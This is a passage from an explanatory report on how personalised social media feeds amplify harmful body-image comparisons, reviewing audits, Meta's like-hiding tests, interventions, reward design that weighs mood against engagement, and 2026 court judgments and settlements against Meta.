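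A scripted account can't be dissatisfied with its body or feel worse after a video, so it can't test the links that depend on psychology. It also starts without the years of viewing, friends and followed accounts that shape a real person's feed. Researchers could improve the test by recording how long secure and insecure people watch each kind of video, then having new accounts copy those viewing times. If the two sets of accounts ended up with very different feeds, ordinary differences in how long people watch would be enough to explain the gap.

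Campaigners also use test accounts, usually to show how bad a feed can get. The Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm* summarises its late 2026 investigation of "looksmaxxing", which means trying to make one's face and body more attractive, sometimes through extreme diets, drugs or dangerous procedures. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts Within Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes how researchers registered six accounts as 13-year-old boys, paused on and liked videos about appearance and muscle building, and scrolled for two hours. One account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes. By the second hour, the group judged that a quarter of recommended posts broke TikTok's rules. It also reports 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations after the researchers simulated worsening anxiety about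 the body.

These results are alarming examples of what TikTok will show a child's account, but they don't measure how often this happens to real boys. The test accounts liked videos as well as pausing on them, so the test can't isolate the effect of pausing. The group also published the figures on a page that asks readers to lobby Congress, and it had a strong incentive to lead with the fastest account.

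*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. A platform can change its ranking between studies or during one. The same paper cites a review that found no audits of Instagram, so there is no obvious outside study to compare with Meta's.

### Choice, amplification or both?

One explanation for unequal exposure is that insecure users search for posts showing idealised bodies or follow people who share them, so the software delivers what they would have found anyway. Another is amplification, in which the software shows them more of these posts than they would choose for themselves. The two can combine, as when a person watches a few such videos out of curiosity and the software then shows them hundreds more.

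People with eating disorders often describe personalised feeds showing them more harmful content. *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 British people aged 18 to 25 who had experienced disordered eating. Its themes include "View One, See More" and "Morbid Curiosity". The second implies that users' own curiosity contributes to what they are shown, but not that they want the result. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 adults who had looked for recovery content. They found supportive content, but were also drawn into repeated weight-loss and beauty videos.

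Users can also receive harmful posts because these are hard to separate from helpful ones. In the 2026 TikTok study, half of 250 posts with recovery hashtags contained elements that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as calorie counts or "before and after" pictures. Among the 42 people with eating disorders, those who received more recovery videos also received far more pro-eating-disorder videos (a correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for the total number of videos each person received). A woman with anorexia may see a thinner person as an upward comparison target even in a video meant to encourage her to eat.

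*Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024) surveyed 230 students. Those who engaged more with videos about appearance and eating said that TikTok recommended more of them. Students who received more of these recommendations also made more upward comparisons, which were associated with worse eating disorder symptoms. These results are consistent with engagement leading to more recommendations, then more comparisons, then worse symptoms. But the survey measured everything at once, so the symptoms could have come first.

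### Does the loop close?

Experiments support the idea that watching certain videos can make people feel worse. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of research on TikTok, body image and eating disorders, describes several studies in which participants who watched fitness, posing or thin-ideal videos were less satisfied with their bodies afterwards than those who watched control videos. Some of these studies linked the lower satisfaction to comparison. Other experiments found that videos promoting acceptance of one's body improved satisfaction, so an adaptive feed could in principle help by learning to show more of them.

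In these experiments, however, the researchers usually chose the videos and showed everyone in a group the same ones, so the results don't show how personalisation changes the effect. Personalisation could make the effect worse by showing each person the particular bodies they envy. It could equally make each additional video matter less, if someone who has already seen fifty thin models hardly reacts to the next.

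There is even less evidence on whether feeling worse leads users to watch more. Griffiths and his co-reviewers discuss a study by Strickland and colleagues that followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks. Students with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive diets, and both disordered eating and engagement increased over time. But the analysis didn't separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students. Some students may have had worse symptoms and watched more diet videos throughout, without either increasing the other.

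Maes and Vandenbosch did separate the two, in a study of 229 Belgian girls over about nine months. They found that using TikTok more than usual didn't predict a change in a girl's body image, and a change in body image didn't predict a change in her TikTok use. The study was too small to detect modest effects, and it measured how much the girls used TikTok rather than what they saw there. Griffiths's group has also recruited people for a six-month study of appearance videos, body dissatisfaction and symptoms, according to NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use*. That study would track the relevant exposure and outcomes for longer, but without random assignment it would still be hard to tell cause from effect.

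### Switching personalisation off

To separate what users choose from what the system amplifies, researchers would measure how insecure people are about their bodies, then randomly switch personalisation off for half of the more insecure group and half of the more confident group. They would record the posts everyone saw and ask participants about their mood and social comparisons several times a day. These invented figures give the share of posts showing idealised bodies.

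| | Personalisation on | Personalisation off |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure users | 10% | 5% |
| Other users | 3% | 3% |

Personalisation raises insecure users' exposure to harmful comparisons by 5 percentage points and doesn't change other users' exposure. Turning it off narrows the gap between the groups from 7 points to 2, so 5 points come from amplification and 2 from something else, such as whom insecure people follow. The gap would stay at 7 points if it came entirely from insecure users seeking out these comparisons, and would close completely if it came entirely from the software.

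The mood ratings would show whether the extra posts affect how users feel. If insecure users saw half as many idealised bodies with personalisation off but felt no better, the laboratory effects might be too brief to affect mood in daily life. Recruiting only insecure users would keep the study small. If switching personalisation off improved their mood by 0.2 standard deviations, a study with about 400 people in each condition would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 6,300 per condition.

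Personalisation can be turned off in several ways. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, usually removes strangers' posts and engagement ranking as well. It would also transform TikTok, where most videos come from accounts the user doesn't follow. A closer test would give each user a feed built for someone else, chosen at random. The posts would be just as engaging for the person they were selected for, but the time the user spent on each one wouldn't affect what she saw next. Another group could keep a personalised feed that no longer adapted to their behaviour, which would isolate the effect of continued adaptation.

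The fitness-app trial described earlier had a control group of this sort, but it didn't measure mood. The best-known tests on social media are the chronological-feed trials that Guess and colleagues ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations* (2024) describes their outcomes as political attitudes and election behaviour. Guess and colleagues did not report effects on wellbeing, so the trials can't show whether a chronological feed is less harmful to insecure users.

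*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a more recent trial in which researchers randomly assigned active X users to either a chronological feed or the platform's algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, partly because the algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. A similar experiment that only turns personalisation off could therefore miss effects that persist.

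The same could happen with comparisons of bodies. If Instagram's recommendations have led an insecure teenager to follow thirty fitness models, a chronological feed will still show her all thirty. Researchers would see little change and might conclude that she had sought the models out, when Instagram had recommended them. A fair test would therefore include new accounts or record how participants came to follow the people in their feeds.

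Researchers may not need a platform's permission for much of this. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a guide to reordering people's real feeds from outside the platform. It describes an experiment on X with 1,256 participants in which a language model scored political posts for anti-democratic content. Researchers could use a similar model to score posts for idealised bodies, then move those posts down the feeds of randomly chosen users to test whether seeing fewer of them improves mood. To find out why the posts were there, they would also need to compare each person's usual feed with an unpersonalised one, as Milli and colleagues did for anger and politics on Twitter.

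## Which design changes reduce the harm, and what do they cost?

Meta has tested hiding how many likes other people's posts receive, which is one of the simplest ways to reduce comparison. It announced the test, known as Project Daisy, in November 2019. People could still see the likes on their own posts. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard Kennedy School discussion paper, reconstructs the project from internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

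| Measure on Instagram | Change with like counts hidden | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 |
| Clicks on advertisements | −0.9% | ±0.3 |
| Time on the app, all users | −0.3% | ±0.2 |
| Time on the app, teenagers | −0.2% | ±0.5 |
| Likes, all users | −1.2% | ±0.3 |
| Comments, all users | −2.1% | ±0.7 |
| Comments, teenagers | −2.7% | ±1.0 |

A 1% loss is $10 million for every $1 billion of revenue, although the margin of error runs from $1 million to $19 million. Users saw about as many advertisements as the control group but clicked on fewer of them. They also found it harder to tell which posts were popular, and some missed being able to. One said he might read a meme with a hundred thousand likes but would scroll past it if he couldn't see the count.

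Meta surveyed about 5,500 younger users in the seventh week, and those with hidden like counts did report some benefits. They rated how often they compared their likes with other people's at 2.44 on average, against 2.64 in the control group, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. They also cared slightly less about their own likes and were more positive about how hiding counts would affect them and others. But they felt no better when they looked at their feeds (3.51 against 3.52).

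These surveys show less comparison and some approval, but not the positive effects on teenagers' wellbeing that the discussion paper credits to the project. Meta's staff seem to have read them the same way. In 2020 they wrote on a slide for Mark Zuckerberg, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures," according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Screenagers. On Facebook, where Meta ran the test only in Australia, younger users compared likes just as often with hidden counts as without.

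Even the fall in comparison on Instagram, an average of 0.2 points, is smaller than one would expect, because people who can't see anyone else's likes should hardly be able to compare them. Some may have answered the question loosely or compared something else instead. Grosser points out in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* that Instagram still showed comment, view and follower counts, which can easily take the place of likes.

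### A judgment call

Meta's internal team tentatively recommended launching the change on Instagram, citing enthusiastic responses from policymakers, the press and academics, but called the decision "a judgment call". It advised against launching it on Facebook, where likes were not a top concern for users. Meta planned the Instagram launch for March 2020 but then held it back. In a later internal document, staff considered blocking the launch because the change missed commercial targets, including revenue.

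*Are you 'frenvious' on Instagram?* (Abril, 2021) reported that by April 2021 Meta was testing an option that let users hide like counts on their own posts, hide them on everyone else's, or change nothing. Instagram released the option that May, with the counts still showing by default. Instagram's *Using research to improve your experience* later cited it among the company's responses to research on how the app affects people.

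Making hidden like counts an opt-in setting reduces both the benefits and the drawbacks. If one user in ten switched it on and got the full effect, average comparison would fall by 0.02 points, instead of 0.2 if counts were hidden for everyone. The teenagers who compare their likes most might not switch it on. Still, Instagram had a reason to offer a choice, because older users gained less from hidden counts and found it harder to spot popular posts.

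Independent experiments on hiding likes add little to the evidence. In *Hiding Instagram Likes*, Wallace and Buil (2020) asked American adults to imagine posting a picture about climate change and getting far more or far fewer likes than they would need to be satisfied, with the count either visible to their followers or hidden from them. Hiding the count reduced negative feeling when likes were plentiful but not when they were few, and it didn't affect loneliness.

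Oddly, participants expected to feel worse after many likes than after few (3.23 against 2.45 on a five-point scale). Wallace and Buil suggest that popular posters feel pressure to keep up appearances. The result may also come from how they selected their sample. They dropped 156 of 436 people for misremembering the scenario, and those who had imagined few likes were much more likely to misremember it, so the groups they compared were no longer random.

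Hiding like counts only from others, as under Project Daisy, leaves another source of distress in place, because a girl whose photograph got few likes would still know. In a 2025 experiment by Xiao and colleagues, young adults who received fewer likes had lower self-esteem, according to Simply Psychology's *Fewer Likes on Social Media Linked to Lower Self-Esteem in Young Adults*.

### Labels and prompts

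Some campaigners and legislators want platforms to label edited photographs so that viewers know nobody looks like that. Sarah McComb and Jennifer Mills reviewed 15 experiments and found that such labels didn't reduce the body dissatisfaction women felt after seeing images of very thin women. Some labels increased dissatisfaction among women already at risk, according to York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women*.

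In two experiments described in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a label on an AI-generated image lowered people's belief in what the image implied, by 0.21 standard deviations in one and 0.25 in the other. But correcting false beliefs may not prevent the harm from comparing bodies. Mills explained in Children and Screens' *Why some social media use affects body image* that young people who know a picture has been edited still want to look like the person in it.

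A company could restrict the editing tools instead. Meta staff proposed disabling beauty filters in 2019, but Zuckerberg rejected the plan even though several senior executives supported it, according to CNN coverage that the Harvard paper cites. TikTok has since announced limits on appearance-altering filters for under-18s, according to Digital Camera World's *TikTok finally admits beauty filters impact sense of self*. Adults can still use them, so a 15-year-old may go on comparing herself with filtered adults, protected only by the extra information viewers get about the effect.

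Prompts are meant to interrupt the comparison itself. Meta's researchers suggested steering people towards other topics after they had looked at a lot of fashion, beauty or relationship posts. They also suggested screens inviting users to pause and reflect. These were proposals, and there is little evidence on how well such prompts work.

Washington State University's *Study suggests a new way to curb social media's body image toll* (2025) describes the closest trial, led by Jessica Willoughby, which asked young women to reflect briefly each day on how fitness posts made them feel. The women compared themselves with others less afterwards, but their appreciation of their own bodies didn't rise significantly, according to The University Network's *How to Curb Social Media's Body Image Toll in Young Women*. In interviews, some said they had unfollowed accounts that made them feel worse. The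 prompts may therefore have worked partly by changing what the women saw, and a platform could make such changes for them.

Not every kind of reflection helps. *Interventions That Use Highly Visual Social Media Platforms*, a 2026 review of trials, includes one in which participants chose their most important value and reflected on it. The exercise produced no significant change in body image or mood.

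### Fewer posts of the same kind

A platform could also limit how many similar posts appear in a row, but a cap on their total share of the feed would do more. If a feed can show two videos of idealised bodies before it has to show something else, they can still fill two thirds of it, the level they reached after twenty days in the earlier invented example of a feed that follows a user's watch time. In the same example, a 10% cap would take effect on the fifth day, whether or not the software had detected that the user was insecure. Both rules depend on software that can recognise the posts, and Meta's existing screening tools missed nearly all the sensitive posts in its study of teenagers.

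The closest trials removed such posts instead of limiting how many users saw. Seekis, Mulgrew and colleagues (2025), in *To detox or not to detox?*, randomly assigned 175 young women to one of four groups for a week. One group took a break from Instagram and TikTok, one limited itself to 30 minutes a day, one cleared its feeds of posts focused on appearance, and one carried on as usual. Satisfaction with appearance rose in the first three groups and stayed the same in the fourth. Wellbeing rose over the whole week only in the group with the time limit.

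Clearing the feed looks cheaper for a company than a time limit, because people can keep scrolling. It appeared to do less for wellbeing, but with about 44 women in each group, the trial can't show whether that difference was real. The women also knew what they had changed and may have expected to feel better.

Two larger trials should add evidence, but neither has reported results. Baum (2026), in *User-Driven Content Moderation and Body Image*, registered a one-week trial that would teach 650 women to remove distressing posts about appearance with Instagram's own controls. Gauthier (2026), in *Curating your Feed*, plans to show Instagram users aged 18 to 35 how to use two such controls, then measure their wellbeing and what they see about six weeks later. Gauthier's trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations with 2,500 people in each group, or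 about 0.18 with 500, the lower end of the plan. If only half of those taught to use the controls do so, the average effect will be about half as large and harder to detect.

A feed could also add a few body-positive posts without removing anything the user follows. Jasmine Fardouly's team had women aged 18 to 25 view a few such posts a day for two weeks, alongside their usual social media. The women became less dissatisfied with their bodies and compared their appearance with others' less, and the improvement in body image was still there four weeks later, according to Neuroscience News' *Small Exposures to Body Positive Content Can Improve Body Image*.

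### When a kinder feed makes people feel worse

Re-ranking a feed can change people's political feelings. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), showing people fewer hostile political posts on X for ten days made their feelings about the two parties less polarised, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports a similar shift of 1.5 points after six months, with little change in use. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They rated their experiences on the platforms 0.04 standard deviations lower, mostly because of the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. These trials targeted political feelings and didn't score posts for social comparison, so they can't show what a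 ranking designed to reduce social comparison would do.

Removing unpleasant posts may even do harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide rude or disrespectful posts and comments from some users of Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks, these users' symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse than the control group's. The share with at least moderate symptoms on a screening questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect.

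One possible explanation for the harm is that seeing strangers be rude to each other may make someone think better of herself, and hiding the rude posts takes away that downward comparison. Participants whose feeds hid these posts did become less inclined to think that they had more good qualities than other people, by 0.19 standard deviations (*p* = 0.037). But loneliness rose by more (0.34), perhaps because many rude posts came from friends or people on the user's own political side. The harm was also greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers.

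This surprising result needs to be replicated. The analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although people dropped out at similar rates with and without the filter. One ranking in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* moved toxic posts further down the feed for 1,400 people, and that trial as a whole found no effect on wellbeing. Perhaps moving a post down does less harm than hiding it, or the smaller study overestimated the harm. Either way, a company would have to measure how people feel, because it can't assume that a feed with nicer posts will make them feel better.

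### Putting mood into the reward

A company that measures mood can build it into the number that its software maximises. In the earlier invented example, upward targets lowered a user's mood by 0.3 points, mixed ones left it unchanged and downward ones raised it by 0.1, but the software counted only minutes. The company could replace minutes with

reward = minutes + *w* × change in mood,

where *w* is the number of minutes of use that the company would give up to raise the user's mood by one point.

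| *w* | Upward | Mixed | Downward | Software's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | Upward |
| 5 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 9.5 | Upward |
| 8 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 9.8 | Mixed |
| 12 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 10.2 | Downward |

Upward targets score 12 − 0.3*w*, so they beat mixed targets, which score 10, until *w* reaches about 6.7. Downward targets score 9 + 0.1*w* and overtake mixed ones when *w* passes 10. A company could therefore set *w* at 5, announce that its software takes wellbeing into account, and go on showing the same comparisons as before.

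The alternative is a hard limit, under which the software maximises minutes of use but can't let average mood fall by more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1 points, the software gets the most minutes by showing upward targets one day in three and mixed targets on the other two, and the user averages 10.7 minutes a day. If the limit applies to each set of targets separately, the software can't use upward targets and shows mixed ones every day.

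Weights and limits differ most when a comparison is very engaging, because only a weight lets enough minutes offset any drop in mood. Suppose the company finds upward targets that hold the user for 20 minutes but lower her mood by 0.6. With *w* at 8, they score 20 − 4.8 = 15.2, and the software shows them every day. Under the limit on average mood, it can show them at most two days a week, with downward targets on the other five.

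A limit on how far users' mood may fall doesn't reward the software for improving their mood once the limit is met. The company also has to decide whose mood to average. An average limit of 0.1 points across 1,000 users would let 100 of them lose a full point each if the other 900 lost nothing. Applying the limit to each user separately would prevent this, but only if the company knew how each user felt.

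### Measuring mood, and agreeing on its price

Software can automatically record how many minutes people spend each day, but measuring their mood requires asking them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the researchers logged 84 million likes, shares and other actions. They received 16,823 responses to their first survey, 5,700 to the second and 3,739 to the last. They also put a single question into people's feeds each week. The organisers acknowledge in the challenge's *Dependent Variables* that people will answer only a limited number of questions.

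Suppose a user's mood ratings typically vary by one point from day to day. To estimate the 0.3-point difference between upward and mixed targets with a typical error of 0.1, the software needs about 200 ratings after each kind of target. If she answers one question a week, collecting those 400 ratings will take nearly eight years. Pooling everyone's answers is much faster but may miss the people whom upward targets hurt most.

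The company could also train a model to predict mood from behaviour and use its predictions as the reward. The ranking software would then favour posts that lead the model to overestimate users' mood. If the model had learned that happy people write "congratulations", the feed might fill with other people's promotions, because users often reply to them with that word.

Survey answers can mislead in a similar way. If the software controls when the question appears, it can learn to ask just after a funny video. The results will also be too high if unhappy users reply less often. Suppose half of a platform's users would rate their mood at 4 and half at 3, and that 20% of the happier half answer but only 10% of the others. The average answer would be 3.67 instead of the true 3.5. Anything that made unhappy users even less likely to reply would look like an improvement. A company can reduce these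 problems by choosing the timing of questions at random and following up with people who don't answer, including those who have left the platform.

The result also depends on which survey questions the company includes in the reward. Project Daisy reduced the time people spent on Instagram and didn't change how good younger users felt about their feeds. It would not have raised a reward based only on minutes and that question about feelings, whatever the value of *w*. If the reward had also penalised how often people compared their likes, the project might have raised it. Experiments can't settle whether less comparison is worth having when mood stays the same, because that is a question about values.

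An experiment can show that upward targets lower a user's mood by 0.3 points, but not how many minutes of use that is worth, so someone has to choose the weight *w*. If the company chooses it alone, the company gains the minutes and the user bears the loss. Users could set it themselves, and researchers have built feeds that give them this kind of influence. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a feed based on what users say they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's feeds by the values they wanted to see, and the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based one. But people may be poor judges of which comparisons will make them feel better, and many never change a default setting.

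A high weight on mood can also work against what the user is trying to do. Diel and colleagues found that people were happier but less motivated on days when they compared themselves downward. With *w* at 12, the software in the example shows a walker only people who walk less than she does, and she may feel happier but stop trying. The company could add a term for effort that counts 500 steps as much as a minute of use, but it would then have to justify that weight too. If she walks 200 fewer steps a day with downward targets than with mixed ones, the score for downward targets falls from 10.2 to 9.8, and mixed targets again score highest.

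### Making the software try something else

Even with a better reward, software can settle on one kind of comparison too early, or keep choosing it after the user has changed. Forced exploration, a rule that makes the software keep trying other options, partly fixes this. For example, Zhu and colleagues suggested that their walking app periodically show a mixed set. If a rule had reserved one day in five for that set, the app would have shown it on about 44 days instead of 13.

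Showing users more varied comparisons can reduce engagement only slightly. In the invented example, software that would otherwise show only upward targets loses 0.4 minutes a day if it has to show mixed ones a fifth of the time, and the average fall in mood shrinks from 0.3 to 0.24. The user also gets regular chances to respond to mixed targets. If the software picks the days for these at random, the company can compare her mood after each kind of target without wondering whether she was already having a bad day.

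Forced exploration can correct a mistaken estimate of what keeps a user in the app, but not a reward that measures the wrong thing. If the reward counts only minutes, the software will try mixed targets, again record 10 minutes instead of 12, and return to upward targets on the days it controls. Exploration can also hurt people. To test whether a woman recovering from anorexia still reacts badly to pictures of very thin models, a feed has to show her some. A company could leave such posts out of the random selection for anyone they have hurt before, but it would then never find out whether those users still react badly to them.

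## What have courts and regulators required?

In August 2026 Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers in most of the United States, five years after it had made hiding them optional. The agreement is part of a consent judgment, a court order whose terms Meta and the states negotiated. The states can enforce it in court, but no judge or jury has decided whether their accusations were true. Meta denied them and admitted no wrongdoing, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026) reported in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

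The states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that drove compulsive use, of misleading families about the risks, and of illegally collecting data from children under 13. In June 2026 a federal court in California denied Meta's request for a ruling in its favour without a trial (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The trial opened on 18 August. The two sides settled eight days later, and the judge signed the judgment the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

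Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years under a multistate settlement, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). An independent auditor will check its compliance for five years. The judgment binds Facebook and Instagram and covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida and New Mexico did not join. Texas made a separate agreement that brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

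### A legal rule about social comparison

Section II.D of the judgment, headed "Social Comparison", requires Meta to hide like and reaction counts from users aged 13 to 17 unless a supervising parent agrees to show them. Meta must also stop offering these users filters that mimic cosmetic surgery.

Accounts of the like-count rule differ. The California Attorney General's office calls it a ban, although a parent can lift it. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* (Smalley, 2026), which reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's description, mentions only reactions to teenagers' own posts. The judgment's wording is broader, and Scientific American likewise reports that Meta will hide likes on both teenagers' and other users' posts. If the rule covered only a girl's own posts, she could still see that her friend's photograph had 300 likes.

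The rule also changes the default from showing like counts to hiding them, so a teenager who wants to see them now needs a parent's help. Many more teenagers will go without the counts as a result, although hiding other people's counts didn't make younger users feel better in Meta's own test.

### Two provisions that touch the ranking

Section II.C requires Meta to offer teenagers a chronological feed. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says parents can make this feed the default for their children. Otherwise, Meta can keep ranking the posts a teenager sees by predicted engagement until she chooses the chronological feed.

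A chronological feed still shows the accounts a user already follows, so the option to choose one will be most helpful for new users and for teenagers whose unwanted comparisons come mainly from strangers.

The other provision comes closer to regulating comparison targets. The judgment defines "Sensitive Aggregate Content" to include posts about physiques and about weight or fitness achievements, and Section II.E deals with measures to keep teenagers from seeing such posts repeatedly. It makes sense to regulate repetition, because fifty pictures of marathon medals in a week may be harmful even if one is not. But the judgment records these measures as something Meta already does or will do, so it's unclear how much teenagers' feeds will change.

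The category also depends on what a post shows, not on how the viewer compares with the person in it. A post showing a medal prompts an upward comparison for a new runner but a lateral one for her club's best athlete. To tell these cases apart, Meta would need to know more about both the viewer and the person who posted, which would mean profiling teenagers even more.

The auditor could check this provision by regularly measuring the share of such posts in teenagers' feeds, especially the feeds of those who feel bad about their bodies. This would require tools that detect such posts better than the screening tools Meta used in its own study of teenagers.

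Some of the judgment's other terms may reduce comparisons by reducing use. Teenagers get a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Scientific American also reports prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, much like the breaks that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed.

### What juries and judges have found

Two other American cases reached a decision in 2026. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, by then a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The damages were $6 million, of which Meta owed 70% and YouTube's owner, Google, 30%, according to American Bazaar. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction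 Verdict*.

The case was a bellwether, a trial that lets both sides in a large group of similar lawsuits see how a jury responds. The jury's finding concerns one person's history, so it doesn't show how often these platforms harm other users. It also doesn't establish that social comparison caused the harm.

In the first stage of New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. In the second, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as clean air. He concluded in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing cause of a mental health crisis among the state's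 young people.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had wanted a 15-year plan, but he allowed five years and reduced the sum because other companies shared the blame. He also ordered several changes to the platforms.

| | Judgment agreed with 47 states | New Mexico order |
|---|---|---|
| Like counts | Hidden from users aged 13 to 17 unless a supervising parent agrees | Hidden from under-18s by default unless a parent gives permission |
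| Time limit for under-18s | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it | 90 hours a month, mandatory |
| Personalised feed | Optional chronological feed | No change |
| Oversight | Independent auditor for five years | Reports to the court twice a year for five years |
| Payment | Up to about $17 billion | $567 million, plus the $375 million penalty |

The New Mexico limit averages about three hours a day, but a teenager could spend ten hours on the apps one Saturday and stay within it. The five-year period pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond.

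The judge refused to order any change to Meta's recommendation algorithm, left autoplay and infinite scroll alone, and turned down the state's request for a child-safety monitor. He accepted that recommendations could create harmful feedback loops, but considered the state's requests about the algorithm "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, had testified that Meta could ask users more often what they value and measure value over the long run instead of in short experiments.

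A second Los Angeles trial might have examined social comparison more closely. Two teenagers claimed that the design of social media platforms had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). TikTok and YouTube settled first, followed by Meta in late October. Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled on 2 November, which ended the trial during jury selection. The terms are confidential (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). The teenagers' claims remain allegations, and nobody outside the case can tell whether the companies settled because of the evidence, the jury or the cost.

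### Why courts hesitate to change the ranking

American law gives platforms two main defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so a mother can't normally sue Instagram merely because it carried a stranger's post about extreme dieting. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits the government's power to tell a company what to publish or how to arrange it.

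Plaintiffs have avoided Section 230 by suing over a platform's design. The Los Angeles case focused on features such as infinite scroll and push notifications, according to Digiday's *In graphic detail*. The New Mexico judge also relied on an earlier case about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was travelling. An appeals court had allowed that claim because it concerned Snap's own design, not anything a user had posted.

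Harmful comparison is harder to describe in this way. Infinite scroll can keep someone awake whatever she is watching, but a feed of thin models hurts her because of the content of the posts, which other people made. Like counts are an exception because Meta adds them itself. Biedscheid reasoned that Meta could hide the counts without altering anyone's post, whereas changing the algorithm would affect which posts people saw.

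A plaintiff who wants to change the ranking has to answer both defences, because defeating one can support the other. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl to whom TikTok had recommended a video of a choking challenge. It held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. TikTok can then argue that the First Amendment protects that expression, or return to Section 230 if the recommendation is treated as merely a way of arranging other people's videos.

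Another court has been less receptive to the First Amendment defence. California's SB 976 restricts addictive feeds for minors. Meta (2025) challenged its limits on personalised feeds as a violation of free speech, and TikTok and Google brought similar challenges. On 6 August 2026, the same day as the New Mexico ruling, a judge seriously weakened the companies' broad argument that these features are protected speech, according to EPIC (2026), which supported the state. The two decisions don't strictly conflict, because the California case concerned a law and the New Mexico case concerned a set of requests by one state.

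The difference suggests that a rule switching off personalisation for every topic is easier to defend than a cap on posts about bodies. The cap singles out a kind of speech, even if it is more precise and would do more about comparison. Limiting such posts to 10% of a teenager's feed would address the New Mexico judge's complaint about vagueness, but not his constitutional objection.

States can sometimes secure terms through a settlement that they could not impose. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers doubt the terms Meta accepted would survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or a court had required them. The measures on physiques and fitness achievements look especially vulnerable because they depend on what posts are about.

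### Objections to the settlement

EPIC calls the new commitments an improvement but points out that most follow existing state laws and many overlap with tools Meta already claims to offer. A more basic complaint is that the judgment regulates features around the ranking but doesn't change what the ranking is designed to maximise. Meta doesn't have to include users' mood in that measure, or show that teenagers' personalised feeds don't harm them.

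Meta complains that the judgment leaves out its competitors. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), it argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, and calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. Meta has an interest in making this argument, but the adults who left Instagram in the 2025 experiment did move all the freed time to other apps. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit on Facebook and Instagram will fall from two hours to one.

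Privacy is a further concern, because Meta has to know who is under 18 before it can treat teenagers differently. It can guess people's ages from what they do online or ask them for proof. According to evidence in the New Mexico case, about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 and 1,031,000 adults used Instagram in the state during one month of 2024. If software correctly identified 90% of those teenagers and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults, about 52,000 adults would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's account, and nearly 20,000 teenagers would still get an adult account.

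Proof of age is harder to get from younger teenagers, who often have no driving licence or passport. Federal privacy law also restricts collecting data from children under 13, even to check their age. Biedscheid thought the law prevented him from ordering stricter checks, and adopted measures he called "far from ideal or sufficient".

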